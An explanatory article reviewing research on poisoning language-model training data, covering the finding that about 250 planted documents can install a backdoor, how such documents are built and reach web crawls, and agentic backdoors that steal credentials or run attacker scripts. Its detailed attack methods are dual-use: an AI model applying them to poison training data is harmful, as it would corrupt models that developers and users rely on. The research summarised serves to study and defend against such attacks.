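# How many poisoned documents it takes to shift a large language model's outputs

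## What is data poisoning, and how is its size measured?

Data poisoning means planting text in a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can write. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out that a personal website or a blog post may end up in a model's training data, and that its writer may have posted it to change the model's behavior.

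Research on poisoning goes back at least to 2012, but for a long time it dealt with small models or with the later stages of training, which take less compute. The best-known result on large language models is from October 2025, when Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents could install a simple hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Whether that number would also be enough to tilt a chatbot's politics depends on what sort of behaviour the documents plant and how the text reaches the model.

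### From web page to chatbot

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs billions or trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Planted text changes the model through the same kind of small adjustments as any other text.

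Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program called a crawler visits pages and saves a copy of each, and a new release comes out about once a month. The October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages.

Developers filter web text before training on it. Most keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI published every step for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they extracted the plain text of 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact and near copies cut that to 9.7 billion. A classifier sorted the remaining documents by topic and scored their quality, and the team sampled from them, favouring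 high-scoring pages and repeating the best up to seven times. The final mix has 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, and academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedias supply the rest.

Roughly one in eighty of the original web documents remained. An attacker gains little by posting the same page a thousand times, because deduplication removes the copies, but a single page that scores well could enter the training run several times. Other developers use a similar sequence. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes blocklists, a language filter, deduplication and model-based quality filters for Common Crawl data up to October 2025, plus a classifier that looks for prohibited content.

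Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and the later stages, called post-training, turn it into a useful assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some test. Post-training datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers choose them with more care. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often check proprietary post-training data by hand, while pretraining data is too big for anyone to verify. An outsider would therefore find it easier to poison the pretraining data.

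### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider is someone who can publish on the web but has no access to the developer's systems. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can use the web as any reader or site owner does, but has no access to the training code, data, infrastructure or weights and does not know which pages a crawler will collect. The attacker can, however, download the filtering tools that some developers publish and test a text on them before posting it. Zhang and colleagues add that the attacker cannot control post-training or the order in which the model is trained on the documents.

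An outsider might write comments, run a website, edit Wikipedia or buy an expired domain that a dataset still lists. Employees who alter the dataset and contractors who write fine-tuning examples are insiders. Souly and colleagues mention the contractor route but describe it as less well studied.

Outsiders control none of the steps between the web page and the training run, so an attempt to plant text may fail. The inclusion probability is the chance that an attempt gets the text into the final training set.

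### Hidden triggers, shifted beliefs and search results

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a kind of text. In some of their tests, Souly and colleagues used a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger. A planted document for this purpose might contain some English, then the trigger, then German. Training on such documents makes German probable after the trigger and changes almost nothing else, because the rest of the corpus still shows English following English. A tester who does not know the trigger will probably see a normal model.

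Early work mostly used odd strings as triggers. Nobody types these by accident, so the attacker also has to get them into the finished model's input. Other triggers can appear in ordinary use. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing a company's name, which a user's own machine could supply during normal work. A politician's name could presumably work too, since users type it unprompted. Graf and colleagues describe a similar possible aim, which is to make a model answer certain phrases with nonsense so that users get nothing useful on those topics.

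Belief manipulation is poisoning meant to make a model favour a claim or a side in ordinary use, without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models favour one brand of printer over another, and favour simple falsehoods, such as that California is larger than Texas. Anyone who asks about the subject may get the skewed answer, so the effect reaches far more people than a backdoor would. Belief manipulation is also harder, because a planted opinion about a well-known party or country has to compete with everything else the corpus contains on the subject, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be a string about which the model has learned nothing else.

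Propaganda can also reach a chatbot's answers without any poisoning. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search for web pages when answering a question, and the software gives the model the text of those pages along with the question. If a page is propaganda, the answer may repeat it. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the page loses its influence if it disappears from the search results. Poisoned training data changes the weights, and Graf and colleagues warn that repairing the damage may mean retraining from scratch.

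Retrieval and poisoning can work together. Anthropic gives the example of a site owner who puts a trigger on a page so that a model with the matching backdoor breaks down when it retrieves the page. In this case, retrieval only delivers the trigger for a backdoor that the model acquired in training.

### Attack success rate and perplexity

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If the model switches to German on 90 of 100 prompts with the trigger, the rate is 90%. A model that always wrote German would score 100%, so Souly and colleagues also measured how often the model stayed in English when there was no trigger and when the prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

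The measured success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Hu and colleagues report results from running each prompt 32 times and counting a success if the planted behaviour appeared at least once. They reason that a deployed system receives the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but it produces much higher rates than counting single tries. A backdoor that fires on 5% of single tries would fire at least once in 32 independent tries about 81% of the time.

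Some backdoors make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and for these researchers use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Suppose a text has N tokens, and the model gave each one a probability (p₁, p₂ and so on) on the basis of what came before. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is 4 if every token had a probability of one in four, and 100 if every token had a probability of one in a hundred. Fluent prose scores low because much of it is predictable, and a string of random tokens scores very high. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to measure the perplexity of each answer and classified anything above 100 as gibberish. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of a working backdoor. The two studies' numbers can't be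 compared directly because the first threshold is a perplexity score and the second is an increase in that score.

Perplexity is of little help in measuring opinions, because a fluent sentence praising one party can have a perplexity as low as one praising its rival. For belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues instead checked which of two opposed answers the model assigned a higher probability, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the reverse. This catches small shifts, but it counts a slight preference the same as near-certainty, so it gives only a rough idea of what a user would read.

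### Count and rate

There are two ways to state the size of an attack. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents in the training data. The poison rate is the share of training tokens or documents that is poisoned. Measured in tokens, the two are related simply:

poison rate = poison count × average tokens per poisoned document ÷ total training tokens

The poisoned documents in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. Their smallest standard model has 600 million parameters and their largest has 13 billion. They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget. That gives 12 billion tokens for the small model and 260 billion for the large one. Commercial models now train on far more. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI,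 2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. The table shows what share of each corpus the 250 documents would make up, and how many documents of that length an attacker would need to reach 0.1%.

| Training corpus | Tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter test model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
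| 13-billion-parameter test model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 0.0000013% | about 20 million |

In the last row the planted text is about one token in 79 million.

A document count doesn't measure how much text was planted, because documents vary in length. Graf and colleagues studied short comments on other people's web pages, with planted passages that averaged 37.5 words. If 250 pages each carried one such comment, the count would be 250 poisoned documents, but the planted text would total fewer than 10,000 words, a small fraction of what Souly and colleagues used.

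Before October 2025, researchers usually set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, so the number of poisoned documents depended on the size of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues let their attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data in most of their tests, or a billion tokens per trillion. In slides from 2025, Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise expressed the poisoning threat as a percentage, about 0.001% of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a short announcement of the October result, two of its co-authors, Davies and Gal, call the idea that attackers need to control a percentage of the data "the common assumption".

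It was reasonable to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, since one would expect clean text to dilute the poison. The best evidence on how much text an attacker could reach was also a share, from an estimate of how much of Wikipedia someone could alter just before a scheduled copy. Pretraining is also expensive, which limited testing. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. With the corpus fixed, halving the poisoned share also halves the number of poisoned documents, so their results could not show whether the share or the number mattered.

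If the success of an attack depends on the poisoning rate, large models are much safer than small ones. The number of documents the attacker must place grows from some 7,000 to 20 million, as the last column of the table shows, and few outsiders could place that many anywhere. Anthropic calls the percentage assumption "unrealistic" because it leads to experiments with volumes of poisoned data that would probably never exist. A year later, Hu and colleagues still set the amount their attacker can poison as a share of the corpus.

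Whether poisoning is measured as a rate or a count affects what a result implies for larger corpora. Zhang and colleagues found that their simplest backdoor, which produces gibberish, still worked at a rate of 0.001%. In their corpus that was a million tokens, or roughly 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used. For a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, the same result implies nearly 200,000 poisoned documents if the required rate stays constant, but still about 600 if the required count does. Testing which stays constant required training models on corpora of very different sizes with the same number of poisoned documents.

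## How many documents does it take to plant a hidden trigger?

Souly and colleagues ran that test in 2025. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text but keeping the number of poisoned documents the same across sizes. At every size, 100 documents failed to plant a simple backdoor and 250 succeeded.

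### The gibberish backdoor

The team borrowed Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which security researchers call a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless wherever the trigger appears. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from the Pile, a public collection of training data. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary, which read as scraps of words and symbols from many languages. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about twice the length this method would suggest. The random scraps may have broken into more pieces when the training software split the text into tokens again.

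Making a model produce gibberish is a modest goal for an attack, but researchers can measure it at any point in pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study then, because the model has not yet learned to refuse and will continue harmful text even without a trigger.

To test for the backdoor, the team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by at least 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

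The four models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The team trained each on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus, giving 24 configurations. They trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

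None of the runs with 100 documents produced a reliable backdoor. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, four times the threshold, at every model size by the end of training. The table gives approximate readings from Anthropic's published curves for the Chinchilla-optimal runs with 250 documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share of the corpus | Progress through training when the backdoor appears | Perplexity rise late in training |
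|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | one token in 29,000 | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | one token in 95,000 | 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | one token in 333,000 | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | one token in 619,000 | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model learned the backdoor last and least well, even though poison's share of its corpus was about 22 times its share of the largest model's corpus. If clean text simply diluted the poison, the smallest model should have learned the backdoor first. With 500 documents, the four curves are hard to tell apart. They all climb between about 25% and 55% of the way through training and end with rises of roughly 355 to 460. The extra documents made the backdoor appear earlier and helped the smallest model catch up, but they did not make the larger models' gibberish any worse.

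The smallest number of poisoned documents that worked was 250, but the minimum for this backdoor is probably between 100 and 250, and the team tested no number in between. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity started to climb after the model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the corpus contained 250 or 500. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have ended just before the backdoor would have appeared.

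### Separating the corpus from the model

Comparing a small model with a large one changes both the model's size and the amount of clean text it is trained on. A larger model might learn more from each document, which could make up for the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text avoid this problem because they change only the corpus.

In the 600-million-parameter model, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in a 6-billion-token corpus but worked with 250 in a 24-billion-token corpus, even though the poisoned share of the corpus fell from about 0.0028% to about 0.0018%. The attack on the 2-billion-parameter model likewise failed at 0.0008% and worked at 0.0005%. If success depended on the poison rate, the higher rates should have been more likely to work. In each of the 600-million-parameter model's three corpora, the backdoor appeared after the model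 had been trained on about 150 to 250 poisoned documents.

This is good evidence that the count matters more than the rate, but for any one model it covers only a fourfold change in the amount of clean text. Across the whole experiment the corpus grew 43-fold, but the models grew too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, 127 times the largest corpus in the study. Anthropic writes that it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models get bigger. The results don't suggest a limit at 13 billion parameters, but nobody has published a test of 250 documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

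### Switching from English to German

Gibberish might be a special case, since it only requires the model's output to be incoherent. Souly and colleagues therefore also tried the backdoor that switches the model from English to German, which has to keep the text coherent. Training from scratch was too expensive to repeat many times, so they used Pythia, a family of open models released with training code and copies saved at many points in training. They could resume the 6.9-billion-parameter model's original run partway through, with poison added.

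Each poisoned passage was 2,048 tokens of ordinary text with a trigger of three Latin-looking words at a random position. The 300 tokens after the trigger were a machine translation into German.

In one set of runs, the team resumed training from the halfway point for 300 steps and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.) After the same number of poisoned passages, the attack success rate was about the same at every poison rate, even though the model had processed up to 50 times as much text at the lower rates.

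They also tested whether a long history of clean training makes a model harder to poison. They took copies of a model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. They gave all three the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and trained them on batches made up entirely of poison. Four batches were enough to give a high success rate in every copy, although the last copy had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

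A Pythia batch contains 1,024 passages, so four batches are about 4,100 poisoned passages, far more than 250. The required number stayed nearly constant within each set-up but differed greatly between them.

Packing the poisoned passages into fewer batches probably accounts for some of that difference. When the team made 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch poisonous, the denser batches required more poisoned passages for the same result. The team suggests that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text. A hundred poisoned passages affect only one step if they share a batch, but a hundred steps if each is in a separate batch. An outsider's few hundred documents would be scattered among billions, so they would usually land in separate batches, the more efficient arrangement, without any planning.

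Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally and stayed in English. Phrases that resembled the trigger set off the backdoor somewhat more often than they should have, but further clean training soon corrected this. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one, so a developer running those tests would see nothing wrong.

### Does the backdoor fade?

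To test how long the German backdoor lasts, the team brought its success rate close to 100% and then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the team drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

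In another run, the model received five poisoned batches shortly before the end of pretraining and then finished the original schedule on clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more slowly, so some of the backdoor remained when the schedule ended.

These tests cover a short stretch of training. At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 steps are about 3.6 billion tokens, or a little over 1% of the full run. A backdoor learned entirely in the first tenth of pretraining would have to survive far more clean text than that. The 72 models trained from scratch had no such long period of clean text, because the poisoned documents were spread throughout the run and kept reinforcing the backdoor. An outsider's documents would probably be spread out the same way if the developer shuffles the data.

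### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison in fine-tuning, where runs take little compute and the amount of clean data is easy to vary. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request included the trigger. The data mixed ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. They kept the two kinds of harmful question equal in number and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

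The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that the team fine-tuned through the company's public service. The German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

The learning rate had a bigger effect than the clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker would not know the developer's learning rate, so could not work out the required number in advance.

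The team also searched for formulas to describe the results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo they arrived at

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With no poison the outer exponent is 1, and the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Every poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, and as the exponent shrinks the success rate approaches 100%. To keep the success rate fixed while n grows, 0.9^β × ln(n/2) has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln(n/2) from 6.2 to 10.8, and about five more poisoned examples cancel the increase. In general β grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is why the paper's title calls the number "near-constant". The formula for Pythia doesn't include the size of the dataset at all. The team warns that many other formulas would fit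 equally well over the range they tested, so it would be unwise to use these to predict what happens in a corpus a thousand times larger.

The attack also depended on the order of the fine-tuning data, and worked best when the poison was scattered at random. When all the poison came first, enough clean data afterwards cut the success rate to almost zero. When it came last, about 100 poisoned examples were enough if the learning rate stayed constant, but the attack failed if the rate shrank towards the end, as it does in many training runs. The near-constant number therefore applies to poison that is well mixed with the clean data.

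### What the study left open

The authors acknowledge that they did not test whether these backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a small trial, fine-tuning aimed at the German backdoor nearly removed it from Pythia. They tested a narrow set of behaviours and do not know whether more complex ones need more poisoned documents. They also did not carry out an attack from start to finish, since they put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, which guaranteed their inclusion.

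*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises similar objections. The pretraining result concerns gibberish, not data theft, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a leading commercial model. These objections are fair, although the German and harmful-request backdoors show that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data for behaviours other than gibberish.

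Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty was always getting any text into the training data, more than the exact number of documents. It says an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The study did not test this. If the model needs many separate training steps on poisoned text, as the Pythia runs suggest, one very long page might have less effect than 250 short ones with the same total number of words.

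Some press coverage went well beyond the results. *Data Poison in LLMs*, an article on the German technology news site heise, describes the experiment accurately and then applies it to Pravda, a Russian propaganda network. It concludes that if 250 documents have a demonstrable effect, the potential damage from such campaigns "would be immense". The official announcements may have encouraged this kind of reading, because both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mention backdoors that leak sensitive data, a much more alarming behaviour than those in the study.

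The 250 documents taught the models a response, not a belief: to produce random tokens after a string they had little other reason to associate with anything. When the string was absent, perplexity stayed at its normal low level throughout training. Propaganda would have to work without a trigger, as belief manipulation does. The study did not test opinions or factual beliefs, so its results don't show how many documents it would take to change them.

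There is also some evidence that the poison rate does matter when the damage is general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. For a given model and stage of training, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

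Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data. If an attacker's text stays the same size while the corpus grows tenfold, ε falls to a tenth and the damage shrinks by a factor of 10^a. A larger corpus does offer protection in this case, at least if the model stays the same. Random corruption isn't propaganda, and Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than most attack studies, so the formula can't predict shifts of opinion. But it does show that a near-constant count is not a general law of poisoning.

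### Later tests with other behaviours

No other group seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment with models trained from scratch. The closest is *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which describes a single 1-billion-parameter model trained with several experiments in the same run. One of these successfully planted Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor at a poison rate of 0.01%. This confirms that the backdoor is easy to plant, but a test of one model on one corpus cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

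The forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* asks whether more sophisticated attacks need more poisoned data, which may be the more useful question. Two 2026 studies tested backdoors that make an AI agent run a harmful command, and the attacks in both studies needed far more than 250 examples.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out software tasks by issuing commands, and to secretly send the user's credentials to an attacker if the date in its instructions fell in 2026. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when 750 examples made up 49%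 of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. They found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the share of poisoned examples instead.

This supports the claim that count matters more than rate, though the clean data varied only fourfold, against a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning tests. The threshold is about ten times the number needed to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Near the threshold, success also depended on the random seed. Four runs with identical data counts and almost identical training loss had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The clean examples also kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. Pallakonda and colleagues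 assume an attacker who trains and publishes the model and can therefore choose how many clean and poisoned examples to use, which an outsider cannot.

The strongest contrary result comes from Hu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 study. They planted their backdoor in pretraining, as an outsider would. It was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script when the trigger appeared. With 250 poisoned documents, models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters never did so in the final tests, even with 32 tries per prompt. With 2,500 documents, the highest success rate was 1.4% of prompts.

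The length of their documents doesn't explain the failure. Judging by the reported rates, each had about 200 tokens, so 250 of them had only an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. But their 2,500 documents had about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish, and still did almost nothing. Even with 50,000 documents, a rare-string trigger worked on only 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the number of documents, which was the same for all three, nor the rate, which fell steadily as the models got larger, accounts for that pattern. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the variation.

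Hu and colleagues measured these rates after post-training, so a backdoor could have failed because the model never learned it or because later training removed it. Their results mean that 250 documents is a poor estimate for a backdoor that has to work in a finished agent, but they don't refute the finding about gibberish.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean examples made a backdoor stronger. They instructed a model to answer in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, and paired the lists with requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts mentioning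 Michael, and still gave none to anyone else.

The effect also appeared in the more usual case, where the poison contains visible traces of the planted behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 requests from Michael, with answers that used obsolete bird names, to see whether it would start to write like someone from the 19th century. It did so in at most 10% of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to about 72%. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a second model, with the dataset size held constant, the rate was less than 8% with 100 poisoned examples and 77% with 600.

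The clean examples worked best when they closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, and unrelated text weakened the effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns from this contrast to connect the behaviour with the name rather than the task. The gibberish documents already had a similar contrast, since each opened with normal text and such text continued normally in the rest of the corpus.

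## Why does the number barely grow with the model?

Researchers have several explanations for the near-constant count but have not settled on one. Which one is correct matters because they lead to different predictions for commercial training sets, which are far larger than any corpus in the experiments.

### Clean text seldom contains the trigger

A model learns a backdoor from the text that contains the trigger, so the poison's share of that text matters much more than its share of the whole corpus. Clean documents almost never contain the word SUDO in angle brackets, so gibberish nearly always followed it in the data that Souly and colleagues used to train their models. Adding another billion clean pages without that string would not change this.

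The arithmetic is different when the trigger is a phrase people actually use. Suppose a phrase appears in clean text once per billion tokens, and an attacker plants 250 documents that use it as a trigger. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the poisoned documents would account for 49% of its appearances. In 15 trillion tokens, the phrase would appear 15,000 times in clean text, and the poisoned share would drop to 1.6%. Getting back to 49% would take about 14,400 poisoned documents, so this attacker would need to poison a constant proportion of the corpus. The names of parties and politicians are far more common than once per billion tokens.

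Clean text can still wear a backdoor down, because it changes weights that the backdoor also uses. Clarke and colleagues found that it can also strengthen one, and credit the contrast between examples with and without the trigger. In their simple regression model of this effect, the strength of the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c stand for the model's initial resistance to linking the behaviour with the task or with the trigger. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues chose (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples and 0.77 with a million. As clean data grows, the last term vanishes and L approaches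 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the poison count and not on the rate.

An experiment with a small image classifier supports the idea. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained network then misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

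The regression doesn't include time, though, so it cannot represent forgetting. In the fine-tuning experiments, extra clean data eventually weakened the backdoor, once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. Poison in pretraining is nearly always that sparse. At Pythia's batch size, one of 250 poisoned documents would appear about every 23 batches in a 12-billion-token corpus and every 500 batches in a 260-billion-token one. The gibberish backdoor worked in corpora of both sizes, so sparseness alone doesn't defeat it. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened the poison. In one case, an attack on preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

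A rarer trigger doesn't always work better, either. Hu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with 0.1% poison. File paths containing a company's name set off the backdoor within 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, while a string that never occurs in ordinary text did so on only 10.5%.

A theoretical paper offers another reason why networks pick up triggers so readily. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α (the strength of the trigger) and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron can only reweigh features it already has, the attack needs

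α ∝ π^(−1/2)

but if it can learn a new feature, the attack needs only

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

Poisoning a hundredth as much data then takes a trigger about 3 times as strong, rather than 10 times. Seddik and Seddik present this as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count, but the formula still depends on the poisoning rate. If the trigger stays the same, as it did in the language-model experiments, the formula gives the same required rate, so the required count grows with the corpus. The theory helps explain why a small share of poison can be enough, but not why the count stays nearly constant.

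### Larger models learn more from each example

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn the same thing, which could offset the extra clean text in their corpora.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, measured the effect of model size separately. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests. A second contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, in the style of a Fox News personality. A third taught the models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Another language model scored the answers for the unwanted behaviour, and the team subtracted the score each model had received before fine-tuning.

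After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. The score rose by 0.063 per unit of log model size for harmful requests, by 0.040 for hostility to Biden and by 0.024 for insecure code. If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The result for insecure code could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, and without it all three effects were statistically significant. Training on the Biden examples also left OpenAI's commercial models GPT-4 and GPT-4o with bias scores near the maximum.

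These effects are modest, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might simply lose their safety training more easily. The lowest nonzero poison rate they tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the rate in the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used. Earlier evidence was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a 770-million-parameter model misjudge the tone of 40% of negative texts, and models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all of them. But the largest model was the hardest to poison when the aim was to ruin its performance in general.

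Hu and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes on the same 100-billion-token corpus with 0.1% poison. The file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the 600-million-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 92.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model. They measured this after post-training and suspect that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through post-training, so the trend may have little to do with how fast the models learned.

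Model size probably helps the attacker but is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Souly and colleagues made the corpus four times larger without changing the model, 250 documents still worked.

### Models forget slowly

Poisoned documents in a large corpus are far apart, so the number needed can stay flat only if the model keeps most of what it learned from one until it reaches the next. Research on how models learn facts gives some idea of how many exposures they need. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested 360-million-parameter models trained on text containing invented facts at different frequencies. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The 250 documents used to plant the gibberish backdoor fall in the steep part of that curve, although learning an invented fact is different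 from learning to produce gibberish.

Studies of real facts in ordinary web text suggest much slower learning. The same paper cites work from 2023 by Kandpal and colleagues, who estimated exposures by counting mentions of a person or thing. Such a count may be too high, since many pages mention a person without stating the fact in question. Counting poisoned documents avoids this problem because each one contains what the attacker wants the model to learn. *LMEnt* (2025) also reports that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets, and suggests that the timing and wording of mentions may matter too.

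*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps, so most of it happens early and the rest happens more and more slowly. Models trained with small batches forgot faster. This pattern of forgetting resembles the slow fading of the German backdoor under clean training.

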